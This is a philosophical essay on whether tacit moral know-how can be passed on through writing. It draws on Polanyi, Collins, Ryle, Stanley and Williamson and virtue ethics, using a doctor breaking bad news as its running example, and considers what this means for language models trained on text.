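# Whether tacit moral know-how can be transmitted through written text

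## Tacit knowledge, moral competence and language models

Tacit knowledge is what someone knows and uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. The Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) gave the idea its name, and his stock examples were riding a bicycle and recognising a face. Moral life has plenty of others. Some people can comfort the bereaved, or turn down a request without humiliating the person who made it, and would be stuck if a friend asked them to write out how. Ability of this sort is know-how: knowing how to do something, as against knowing that something is the case. (Philosophers disagree over whether know-how is itself, underneath, a knowledge of facts.)

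Parents, teachers and religious orders have long had a practical interest in how much moral know-how writing can pass on. Developers of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now share that interest because these models learn mostly from text. If some know-how was never written down, a reader or a model has to infer it from what was written or do without it.

### Polanyi on knowing and telling

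Polanyi's slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", is ambiguous. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that it might mean that nobody can tell everything at one time, or that there are things nobody could ever tell. Perhaps a person could describe each part of what they know and still never put the whole into words.

Polanyi's own explanation, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), starts with eyesight. A finger moved back and forth in front of the face appears to stay the same size, but when viewed through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it comes closer. Polanyi took this to show that ordinary sight of the finger depends on things at the edge of vision, which the viewer was not looking at and which the paper hides. He called the viewer's awareness of these clues subsidiary and the awareness of the finger focal. The viewer attends *from*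 the clues *to* the finger and sees them jointly as one thing. Some clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, are impossible to experience directly.

Skills have the same structure. A cyclist attends from many small muscular movements to the ride, much as someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick attends from the jerks against the palm to whatever the tip is touching. Polanyi insisted that the cyclist knows how to make the movements. But the cyclist is aware of them only in the subsidiary way, which may not be enough to pick them out, let alone describe them. Focusing on them doesn't help much either, because it takes attention off their purpose. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers, for example, can paralyse himself. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from experts' accounts of themselves, since a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how he stays up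 and still be able to ride.

Polanyi drew experimental support from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who around 1950 flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but could not say which syllables those were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. The experiment shows that people can learn something without being able to report it. But reacting to a syllable is very different from exercising skilled judgement, and Polanyi said he would not have relied on the experiment so heavily without his other evidence.

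He did not think that science could never describe what a skilled person does. In fact he wrote out a rule for balancing a bicycle. To correct an angle of imbalance α, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the imbalance, with a radius r that depends on the speed v:

r ∝ v² / α

A cyclist correcting an imbalance must steer a curve four times as wide if only the speed doubles, and half as wide if only the imbalance doubles. This rule is correct, at least for small angles, but no learner can ride by following it.

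Polanyi allowed that writing can help someone begin to learn a skill. He imagined a person who has never seen a car, memorizes a driving manual, uses its illustrations to find the parts, then sits at the wheel and tries to follow the instructions. The learner gradually connects the words to the pedals and gears, and the text moves to the back of the driver's mind as a skill takes its place. But Polanyi claimed that somebody has to understand and apply the words, that this understanding is tacit, and therefore that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

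Polanyi argued that a teacher can pass on a skill without being able to put it into words, because the pupil discovers by his own effort what the teacher could not tell him. The pupil then cannot tell it either. Polanyi thought apprenticeship was the best setting for this. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him on the apprentice who, by watching and copying, "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master does not explicitly know. A written record of the master at work would, in a sense, let a learner watch, but it would not give the learner anything to try or anyone to point out mistakes.

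### Collins on the reasons for silence

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thought that Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needed to be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls two years of drafts of his book on the subject that "felt like ploughing a swamp" until he saw that he had to work out what *explicit* knowledge was first.

Collins starts with the string, which he defines as any physical thing with a pattern in it, such as ink on paper, sound waves in air or marks on a beach. A string has no meaning until someone interprets it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can transfer through strings, to some extent and in the right circumstances. Collins distinguishes four ways of making knowledge explicit: elaborating, which means adding words until the reader has enough to go on; transforming the string, which means changing its physical form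 so that it has more effect; mechanising, which means building a machine that does the job; and explaining the job scientifically.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that has not been, or cannot be, made explicit. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) classifies it by what prevents it from being made explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not, because of secrecy, habit, the effort involved or oversight. Collins says there is no deep reason it goes unwritten. Often the cause is what he calls mismatched saliences: the person who has the knowledge does not realise what the other needs to be told, and the other does not know what to ask.

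*Somatic* tacit knowledge is knowledge embodied in a person's body and brain, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Science may well be able to describe it, but human bodies cannot perform the skill by following the description. Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions than a human might be able to ride a bicycle using Polanyi's formula.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living in the group. The rules of a language are the standard example. Cycling has a collective part too, because a cyclist in traffic needs a sense of what drivers and other riders expect, which differs between cities. Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He leaves open the possibility that some genius may one day find a scientific explanation of the social.

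Most activities mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and they feel alike to the person doing the activity. A novice who cannot do what the expert does cannot tell whether what is missing is a secret, a reflex or a custom. The remedy in each case is to spend time with the expert, and Collins suggests this is probably why nobody had separated the three before.

### The laser that would not lase

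Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how laboratories learned to build a laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, in 1968 and kept it classified for two years before announcing it early in 1970. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he interviewed had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders, or hired someone who had worked with one.

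In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that people who had only read articles about the laser didn't know that the lead from its capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Nobody had written this down, and a circuit diagram doesn't show it, because its lines show which parts are connected but not how long the leads should be. A builder working from the diagram naturally stood the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. The lead's inductance (its resistance to a rapid change of current) was then too high, and the apparatus looked like a laser but would not lase. Anyone who had been to a successful laboratory copied the complicated metal frame used there to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode.

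Some knowledge in the field went unwritten because scientists kept it secret. One admitted to Collins that he told visitors the truth "but not the whole truth", and others answered questions but volunteered nothing, which revealed little to visitors who did not know what to ask. But even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. Some early builders put in short leads only because the design they were copying had them. Written information could also suggest that more precision was needed than was the case. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a British group found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

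The short lead is a clear example of relational knowledge, because once somebody understands the point, a single sentence conveys it. A longer article does not always solve the problem, however. A later paper on a TEA laser gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, yet an American laboratory that set out to build from it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) describes a similar case, the measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about twenty years a Moscow group reported values that no Western laboratory could match. A Glasgow team matched them in 1999, after working beside a Russian colleague. Among other things, they learned from him or her to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread. A published diagram had already shown a very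 short thread, but nothing marked the length as significant, and a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

### Are the three kinds well drawn?

Thornton, one of several critics of the scheme, argues that it ends up classifying tasks, although Collins set out to classify people's knowledge of them. If a robot can ride a bicycle by the formula, Collins counts cycling as somewhat less tacit, even though the human cyclist's knowledge is unchanged and he can explain no more of it. Thornton calls this "action at a distance". He also doubts that the builders who copied a short lead without knowing why had any knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise. Collins generally replies to such puzzles that to know something is to be able to do it. If he can ride a bicycle, he knows how, whether or not he knows how he does it. He concedes that something in his position is "not quite squared-away",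 since he treats knowledge as stuff that moves around but also holds that only humans know anything.

Thornton seems right that two questions have been confused here: whether somebody can write a task down, and whether a particular reader can then do it. Anyone interested in writing needs to ask both. Polanyi's formula does describe the task in writing, but a human cannot perform the task by reading it, while a machine might be able to. So a human's inability to learn something from a text does not show that a language model can't learn it, nor does a model's inability show that a human can't.

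Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a fully social account of how people understand and interpret one another can explain what Collins uses collective tacit knowledge to explain, without assuming that any knowledge belongs to a collective. *When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough* draws on Martin Heidegger's philosophy to argue that what Collins describes is either not truly tacit or not tacit enough. These disputes are about what tacit knowledge ultimately is. Collins's scheme still holds up fairly well as a list of reasons why knowledge goes untold, and we need such a list to ask which of these obstacles writing can overcome.

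### A doctor with bad news

Moral competence is the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral reasons. It has four parts, and many people are good at one but poor at another. A person has to notice that something in the situation matters and judge what it calls for. They also have to respond with the right manner and feeling, because even a true and necessary remark can be cruel in the wrong tone. Finally, they have to carry the act through, including the dull or frightening parts.

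Take a doctor who must tell a family that a patient will not recover. The patient has been unconscious since a stroke, and his wife and two grown children are waiting in a side room.

Much of what an experienced doctor knows here is relational. The doctor knows to find out first what the family has already heard, to give the pager to a colleague, and to use the word "die" at some point, since a family may come away from softer words believing there is still a chance. The doctor also knows to stop talking after saying it. All of this would fit on a card, but a doctor might never write it down because it seems too obvious, or because the lesson came from a conversation that went badly and that nobody wants to describe.

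Much of the tacit knowledge involved in noticing is relational too. The physician Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, describes a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that his patient is annoyed about it. The knowledge would have been explicit if he had paid more attention or she had said something. Henry and his colleagues filmed routine visits and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the participants' comments were about things they had merely failed to notice at the time, and several patients recognised features of their own way of talking for the first time. These visits were routine, so the proportion may be different when someone is about to receive very bad news.

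Other things the doctor does are somatic. She slows down, lowers her voice, notices the change in the wife's face just before the tears, and controls her own distress without going cold. Henry suggests that tone of voice may also be somatic, because a patient who is talking and trying to remember symptoms has no attention left for the doctor's voice. Producing the tone seems at least as somatic as hearing it. The instruction "speak gently" describes a result without explaining how to produce it, much like telling someone on a bicycle to "stay upright".

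Knowing what a family will take as kind requires collective knowledge. One patient in Henry's study was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one, and Henry observes that to judge this she needed a sense of what counts as kindness *in a doctor*. Collective knowledge also includes knowing whether to speak to the wife or the eldest son, whether a hand on the arm will comfort or seem too familiar, and how long a silence can last before it feels like abandonment. The answers vary between communities and change over time. Henry thinks it impossible to derive a universal rule for such judgements, such as a formula that predicts patients' satisfaction with their doctors.

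Moral judgment draws on more than one kind of knowledge. A doctor may have to decide, for example, whether to speak to a family tonight or wait until a third child's flight lands in the morning. She could have written down most of the considerations beforehand, but how much each should weigh depends partly on what this family and her own profession would regard as decent. Carrying out the decision also takes somatic knowledge, such as how to stay in the chair with a racing pulse. It may also take something other than knowledge, since a doctor can know exactly what to say and still find a reason to send a junior colleague.

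Success is harder to recognize in a conversation with a grieving family than in building a TEA laser. Builders could tell that the laser worked because its beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. There is no such test for the conversation, and two good doctors may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Someone who tries to learn this skill from written accounts must therefore also learn, from those accounts or elsewhere, what success would look like.

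### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its first training, *pretraining*, uses an enormous body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. This is zero if *p* was 1, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or tact, but if a regularity in the text helps with prediction, training can build it into the parameters, even if no sentence states it. *Fine-tuning* is later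 training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as examples of good answers. Developers often add a stage in which people or other models score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the text at any stage may be *synthetic data*, which a model generates, usually to a specification that people have written.

In the side room example, a model in training might be given a transcript that breaks off just after the wife asks, "Is he going to wake up?" The model will predict the doctor's reply better if it has learned what doctors say in that position, and that they often say very little. The transcript doesn't include the doctor's voice, or the pause unless somebody typed it in. Many such conversations are never transcribed at all. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that science has a similar problem, because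 experts settle much in spoken discussion that models cannot access.

Which training text developers should choose depends on why moral know-how is hard to write down. They can use *stated guidance*, which is text that says how to act, such as a rule, a manual or a list of principles. They can also use the *record of practice*, which is text people produced while acting, such as a letter of condolence or a transcript. If most of what a good doctor knows is relational, developers can ask her, write down what she says and generate as many examples as the model needs. If most of it is collective, there is a case for using records of practice, since people who share a sense of what is decent will have left signs of it in what they wrote to one another, including signs they could not have listed. That case is weakened by the fact that people also write cruel and careless letters, and a model learns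 from those too. If the knowledge is somatic, both kinds of text may be inadequate. Synthetic text is limited by its specification, which can ask only for what its writers were able to say, although the model that generates the text has already trained on many letters of condolence and may supply some of what the specification leaves out.

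## Whether know-how can be passed on by telling

Someone who knows a fact can usually pass it on by stating it. *Intellectualism* is the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, and *anti-intellectualism* denies this. If intellectualism is right, a doctor who knows how to break bad news should be able to pass on her skill by writing down the relevant facts for a trainee to read and believe. Both sides have to explain why a stranger can find a house from one sentence of directions, but a beginner can't learn to stay upright on a bicycle from a whole book.

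### Ryle's regress

The modern debate began with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the assumption that acting intelligently means first considering some truth about what to do and then acting on it. His main argument was that considering a truth is itself something people do well or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent considering, that act would need an earlier one too, and so on without end, so nobody could ever get started. Ryle compared this to borrowing money, which would be impossible if nobody had any.

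Ryle also imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all. He may still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him when he needs it, or it does and he fails to see that it applies. He would have the same difficulty with a further maxim about when to use the others. Ryle took a similar case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that as well, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows.

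Ryle was thinking about ethics from the start. One of his examples of knowing how is behaving at funerals, and Matt Dougherty (2020) points out in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that Ryle had already argued in 1940 that genuine moral knowledge is know-how. In the later paper, Ryle rejected the idea that an ordinary virtuous person knows the rules of right conduct "implicitly". Even if people did know such rules implicitly, a fool might know the same ones, and we would still have to explain why the virtuous person applies them well.

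Ryle's worry differs from Polanyi's. Ryle thought that one can always, in principle, state the reasons a skilled person tends to succeed, and he accepted that novices can memorize a logician's formula and find out later how to use it. He thought that putting written principles into practice was harder than writing them down.

The regress argument has not held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes several replies, the simplest from Carl Ginet. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. She uses her knowledge that this opens the door without first thinking about it. If people can use a fact without contemplating it, the regress never begins. Some philosophers have tried to restart it by observing that people can arrive at the right maxim intelligently or unintelligently even without deliberating, and intellectualists have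 answered that too. The regress probably does refute the idea that good people act well by consulting maxims, but an intellectualist can give that idea up. The chess player is a harder case for intellectualists, because he has every fact that anyone could tell him and still can't play.

### Knowing of a way that it is a way

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001), largely on the strength of grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows an answer to the question of where she could find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" seems to have the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question of how she could make it. One answer is enough, since nobody expects her to know every recipe. In outline, their account is:

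A person knows how to do something if and only if they know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for them to do it.

Here S is a person and φ is an action. Stanley and Williamson saw that the account needs a further condition. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes it, and it is true, so she now knows of a way of swimming that it is a way for her to swim, but she would still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that the person must think of *w* under a *practical mode of presentation*.

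A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who sees himself in a mirror without realising who it is may believe that the man he sees has burning trousers. He will do nothing about his own trousers until he thinks of that man as himself, even though, on one common theory, he believes the same thing about the same person both times. Stanley and Williamson proposed that a swimmer differs from a beginner in a similar way. On their view, both know the same fact about the same way of swimming, but the swimmer thinks of it practically, which brings with it complex dispositions to act.

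Ephraim Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, finds the comparison unconvincing. It is natural to say that the man with the burning trousers would see the danger if only he thought of the man in the mirror as himself. But suppose Joe can wiggle his ears and Fred can't, and someone reliable shows them both a way of wiggling and tells them, truly, that it is a way for them to do it. Hardly anyone would say that Fred could wiggle his ears if only he thought about that way a little differently.

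Glick also asks which dispositions are supposed to come with a practical mode of presentation. Suppose a woman in her eighties used to do triple back flips on skis and remembers everything about them, while a man of the same age has read a great deal about ski jumping but has never skied. Neither can do the trick now. Stanley and Williamson hold that an injured jumper keeps her know-how, so presumably the woman still has hers, and the man has none. There should then be something that she is disposed to do today and he is not, but it is very hard to say what. An expert may be able to think of her own way of doing something in a way that an onlooker cannot, but perhaps she can do so because she knows how to do it. In that case, her special way of thinking does not explain her know-how.

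Carlotta Pavese gives the most helpful answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares practical ways of thinking to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given machine can execute. Likewise, a person represents a task practically if she breaks it down into instructions, each of which she can carry out. This is much less mysterious, but it means that whether a written instruction gives a reader a practical way of thinking about a task depends on what she can already do. An experienced cook can carry out the instruction "Fold in the egg whites," but a child reading the same words cannot.

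### The bicycle and the tourist

To learn by *testimony* is to learn something by taking another person's word for it, spoken or written. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, uses testimony to argue against intellectualism, the view that know-how is knowledge of facts. If Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, she knows it too, provided she understands him and has reason to trust him. But if Bill knows how to ride a bicycle and tells Hannah how, she still doesn't know how to ride one. Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Value*, give a similar case in which an expert guitarist describes his special riff to a friend, down to the finger movements and the use of the whammy bar. The friend may come to know that this is the way to play the riff, but he can't yet play it. The argument is that knowledge of facts passes easily by telling and know-how does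 not, so know-how must be something else.

Andrew Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, replies with a case in which telling passes on know-how immediately. Sally, a tourist, wants to visit the house of her favourite composer. A passer-by, Mark, tells her that it is the red house on Bond Street. She believes him, and since she can already find Bond Street, she now knows how to find the house.

An opponent might object that Sally has only learned how one *ought* to get there. Peet takes the objection seriously, because "knows how" is ambiguous. Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, lists four things that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" might mean, following Stanley and Williamson. Hannah might know, of some way *w*, that

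- *w* is a way that Hannah could ride a bicycle;
- *w* is a way that one could ride a bicycle;
- *w* is a way that Hannah ought to ride a bicycle;
- *w* is a way that one ought to ride a bicycle.

Both sides agree that their dispute concerns the first. Bill can easily tell Hannah any of the other three.

Peet separates knowing how one ought to (or may) do something from the knowledge behind the ability to do it, and shows that a person can have either without the other. A spectator at a figure skating competition whose companion points out the triple salchows soon knows how one ought to do a triple salchow, and can recognise a correct one, but cannot do it herself. An IT worker who can clear malware from a computer only by methods her employer forbids has the ability but does not know how she ought to do it. To show that Sally gains the second kind of knowledge, Peet changes the directions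 so that they take her through a forbidden zone, where entering harms other people. She can still find the house, but she has not learned how she ought to find it, because she ought not to go that way.

Poston himself describes a case in which telling seems to work. An expert fisherman hears for the first time how to tie a knot called the Bimini Twist, and can then tie it. Poston says that the fisherman has learned only how one ought to tie the knot, and that his general skill with knots enables him to tie it. Peet therefore imagines Bill, who has never tied a knot and barely knows what one is. Somebody Bill trusts tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the resulting circle and pull tight. If he understands each step and can keep them all in mind, he knows how to tie an overhand knot. The same should hold for a slightly harder knot, and so on. Most people could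 not learn the Bimini Twist this way, but Peet attributes that to their limited ability to take in new information. A sufficiently gifted learner who had all the necessary concepts could "plausibly learn any task in this manner".

On this account, Hannah can't ride the bicycle because she hasn't fully understood what Bill told her. Good instructions for cycling would refer to sensations of balance that she has never had. Peet mentions that learners can come to understand a teacher's instructions better while trying to follow them, an experience familiar to anyone who has taken up a musical instrument. Polanyi's learner driver comes to understand the manual in much the same way.

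If only practice gives a full understanding of the instructions, the claim that telling works once the hearer fully understands may be true, but it offers little to a beginner with a book. That understanding would already include much of what we ordinarily call the skill. Peet also does not think that full understanding guarantees the ability, since a pianist who loses her hands still knows how to play but can't.

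Cath has a different explanation, which I think is the more useful of the two for deciding what to write down. To know how to ride a bicycle, Hannah would have to know that she could ride in Bill's way *in her normal physical state*. That is false, because she could do so only *after training*. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Bill does not have this knowledge and cannot pass it on. The case is different for a door that opens if one enters 4359 and pulls up the handle. Hannah can already press buttons and pull handles, so it was true all along that she could open the door this way. She lacked only that fact, which Bill can tell her in a sentence.

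In *Skill in Epistemology II*, Pavese describes a case in which someone gains know-how by being told something, although Pavese uses it for another purpose. Miriam, blind from birth and brilliant with numbers, has learned the rules of chess in an algebraic translation without having heard of the game. When she regains her sight and sees a chessboard, she can fit the algebra to the pieces in two ways, one of which exchanges the roles of the king and queen. She can follow either set of rules, but she doesn't know how to play chess until somebody tells her which set is chess.

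Cath's condition is probably incomplete. Glick describes a skilled swimmer, Mary, who loses her memory of how she swims while her body stays exactly as it was. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool. Mary knows the relevant fact and in one sense has the ability, but the two are not connected. The strength of each side's claim also matters. Cath notes in a later survey, *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, that Poston needs only the claim that know-how is *more difficult* to pass on than facts are. A few examples, whether easy or hard, do not settle that comparison.

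### The doctor's card

The previous section suggested that much of what an experienced doctor knows about giving bad news would fit on a card. Some of the entries are like the door code. A trainee who reads that she should give her pager to a colleague, or first ask the family what they have already heard, can do it that afternoon. "Speak gently" is more like the bicycle. "Use the word 'die'" falls in between, because anyone can pronounce the word, but a frightened trainee may be unable to say it to a patient's wife.

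The card does tell her how she ought to act in all three cases. Writing conveys this kind of knowledge well, and Peet explains why acquiring it takes so little understanding. Someone who reads that a room has lilac walls, without knowing what colour lilac is, still learns that the walls are lilac. In the same thin sense, a trainee can know that one ought to speak gently. To know it in the sense that would let her do it, she needs a much richer understanding of "speak gently".

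In ethics, however, a thin knowledge of how one ought to act leaves the learner with more to work out than it does in knot-tying. A diagram can show how to tie a Bimini Twist because there is more or less one way to do it. A card cannot show how one ought to talk to a particular family, because that depends on what they have understood, who is listening and how they are taking it. "Be honest, but don't take away all hope" is good advice, and Ryle's chess player could memorise it, but he would still have to work out how to follow it with that family. So writing readily conveys knowledge of how one ought to act when a general description is enough, but conveys much less when the learner must work out how the description applies to a particular situation.

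### Whether the source has to be reliable

Suppose Mark has no idea where the composer lived and wants to mislead Sally. He sends her to a house he has noticed on Bond Street, which happens to be the right one, so Sally will find it. Peet argues that she still does not know how to find it, because her success would be an accident. Peet takes this as evidence that know-how can depend on the teller's honesty and knowledge.

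Cath has tested similar intuitions with a case about a book. Charlie reads *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs* to find out how to change a light bulb. The disgruntled author filled the book with false instructions, but in this one copy a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happens to give correct instructions. Cath says that Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb. Stanley and Williamson had the opposite reaction to a very similar case.

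Peet concludes from these cases that whether intellectualists or their opponents are right about know-how, they will have to revise something. If know-how were simply ability, Sally would get it from a liar just as she does from an honest man. Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*, hold that know-how is an achievement of the knower's own mind, but Peet replies that most of the credit for Sally's new knowledge belongs to Mark. Intellectualists say that Sally knows of a way that it is a way for *her*. That is a first-person thought, and on the usual view nobody can pass such a thought to another person.

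For moral know-how, I doubt it matters much whether Charlie counts as knowing. Cath draws on Katherine Hawley's observation that we mostly care about other people's know-how as clients. Somebody looking for a plumber wants the drains fixed and cares little about how the plumber learned to do it. The family in the side room is in the same position. But reliability still matters, because a reader who follows bad advice about comforting the bereaved may never find out. The people on the receiving end are often too polite or too distressed to say, whereas Sally will soon discover whether Mark's directions were any good, and so will Charlie.

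### Being told what is right, and understanding why

Moral philosophers have had their own argument about telling. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and has lately begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through she asks a friend whom she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that testimony can give Eleanor moral knowledge here, if the friend is right. What Eleanor lacks is moral understanding, and Hills thinks that telling her the reason as well might not supply it. To understand why something is wrong, a person has to be able, at least to some extent, to

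- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- draw the conclusion that it is wrong from the reasons that make it so;
- give the right reasons when she knows only that it is wrong;
- do the last two for cases that are similar but not the same.

The final item matters most. Eleanor could repeat her friend's reason word for word without knowing whether it also applied to leather shoes. She would resemble the pupil who accepts every premise the teacher gives him. Hills sees similarities between moral understanding and knowing how, and Cath suggests that both are hard to pass on by telling because they involve abilities. Words pass on information easily, but people seldom get abilities just from hearing words. Cath quotes Julia Annas, who thinks of virtue as a skill, for the related view that moral knowledge is practical.

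Hills's argument is about Eleanor taking her friend's word for it, not about learning from books. People exercise all the abilities on the list in thought or in language, so a reader can practise them while reading. A book might give Eleanor the reasons and one worked case, then describe three more cases and leave her to judge them. She would be exercising the abilities Hills asks for, although she might exercise them badly without someone to check her answers.

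In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's conception of it is too narrow. One of her objections is that an account built on giving and following explanations cannot make sense of how important first-hand experience is in coming to understand moral matters. In her earlier paper *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), she argues that relying on testimony is no more problematic in morals than elsewhere.

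The difference matters for people who act well but cannot say how. A nurse may always notice when a joke at the bedside has gone too far, yet only be able to say that it "felt off". She does poorly on Hills's list, which requires explanations, but on Sliwa's account she may understand a great deal. Sliwa's account seems closer to what we admire in her, though Hills's list has the advantage that we can test it on paper. On either view, having many separate pieces of moral knowledge is different from being able to reach new ones.

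### What is left for a reader with only text

For Ryle, a trainee who has read everything written about giving bad news but has never met a patient has the truths and still lacks the skill. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," he wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and inculcating takes time and exercise. But Ryle also counted reasoning and judging as things that people do, well or badly, and the trainee has practised both while reading. Poston, like Carter and Pritchard, would expect reading alone to leave her unable to do most of what she has read about, but does not claim that this must hold in every case.

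Stanley and Williamson would say that the trainee may know that the right way to do the task is a way for her to do it, but that she doesn't yet think of it practically. As Hawley put it on the intellectualist's behalf, a textbook might teach me that something is a way for me to swim, but I would need to practise to think of it practically. So on this question the intellectualist and the anti-intellectualist give the trainee nearly the same advice, though they disagree about what know-how is.

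If Peet is right, the textbook's author should explain more, breaking the task into smaller steps and spelling out the concepts that a beginner lacks, and an exceptionally able reader might acquire the skill by reading alone. If Cath is right, it matters more to find out what readers can already do. A sentence such as "they may want you to stay after you have told them" can complete the skill of a kind and observant person but may do nothing for someone who cannot tell when a family wants company.

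A language model is exposed to text in two quite different ways. When a user or developer writes an instruction for a finished model, that is a form of telling, and the arguments about telling apply fairly directly. The instruction should work if the model can already do what it describes, as Hannah can already press the buttons. Some people think of fine-tuning similarly, as drawing out abilities that a model already has. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts text and is adjusted. This looks more like drill than testimony, since the model does not accept anything on someone's word. Poston's argument does not show that such drill cannot produce an ability.

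Whether writing can pass on an ability also depends on what the ability is. Nobody can practise cycling on paper, but someone who learns to write letters of condolence by reading and attempting hundreds of them is practising the skill itself, because a letter is made of words.

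## Virtue as a skill and what it implies for machines

A person could become very good at writing letters of condolence without being kind. How far that ability is from kindness depends on how closely virtue resembles skill. According to the *skill model of virtue*, people acquire and exercise a virtue such as kindness much as they do a practical skill. If so, writing can perhaps help a person or a machine become better morally in the same ways it helps a builder or a chess player improve.

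### Builders and lyre-players

Plato and Aristotle both compared virtue to skill. In one of Plato's dialogues, an aristocrat complains that Socrates is always talking about cobblers, fullers, cooks and doctors. Socrates admired these people because they could explain what they were doing, whereas the people he questioned about virtue or piety could not. Aristotle was more interested in how people learn. He wrote that people become just by acting justly and brave by acting bravely, in the same way that they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre.

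Aristotle's virtuous person also has to act in a certain spirit. Annas (2016), in *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, describes someone who does a generous thing with effort and regrets it afterwards. That person has self-control but is not yet generous, since a generous person gives readily and has no conflicting desire. Annas thinks that people become virtuous only through experience, guided by others who already have the virtue, and not just by reading books, though she counts books and films among the places where learners find people to imitate.

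Modern philosophers differ in how literally they take the comparison. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Matt Stichter distinguishes a weak claim that virtues merely have skills associated with them, a moderate claim that virtues and skills have a similar structure, and a strong claim that virtues are skills. He defends the strong claim and counts Annas as another supporter. Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, interprets her as saying only that virtue is like a skill. This reading fits better with her remark that virtue involves more than skill.

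Stichter cites estimates that expertise takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of practice at things the learner cannot yet do, with feedback on mistakes. If virtue is an expert skill, as the strong version holds, very few people will be fully virtuous. Many could still be competent, just as most drivers are safe though hardly any are experts.

### What a kind person sees

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell calls this sensitivity a sort of perception. She may not be able to describe it, and may think of what she does only as "the thing to do". She must also be able to tell when what matters is one person's right to something, not that another will be upset. McDowell concludes that kindness is inseparable from fairness, and that the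 virtues are really a single sensitivity to what situations require.

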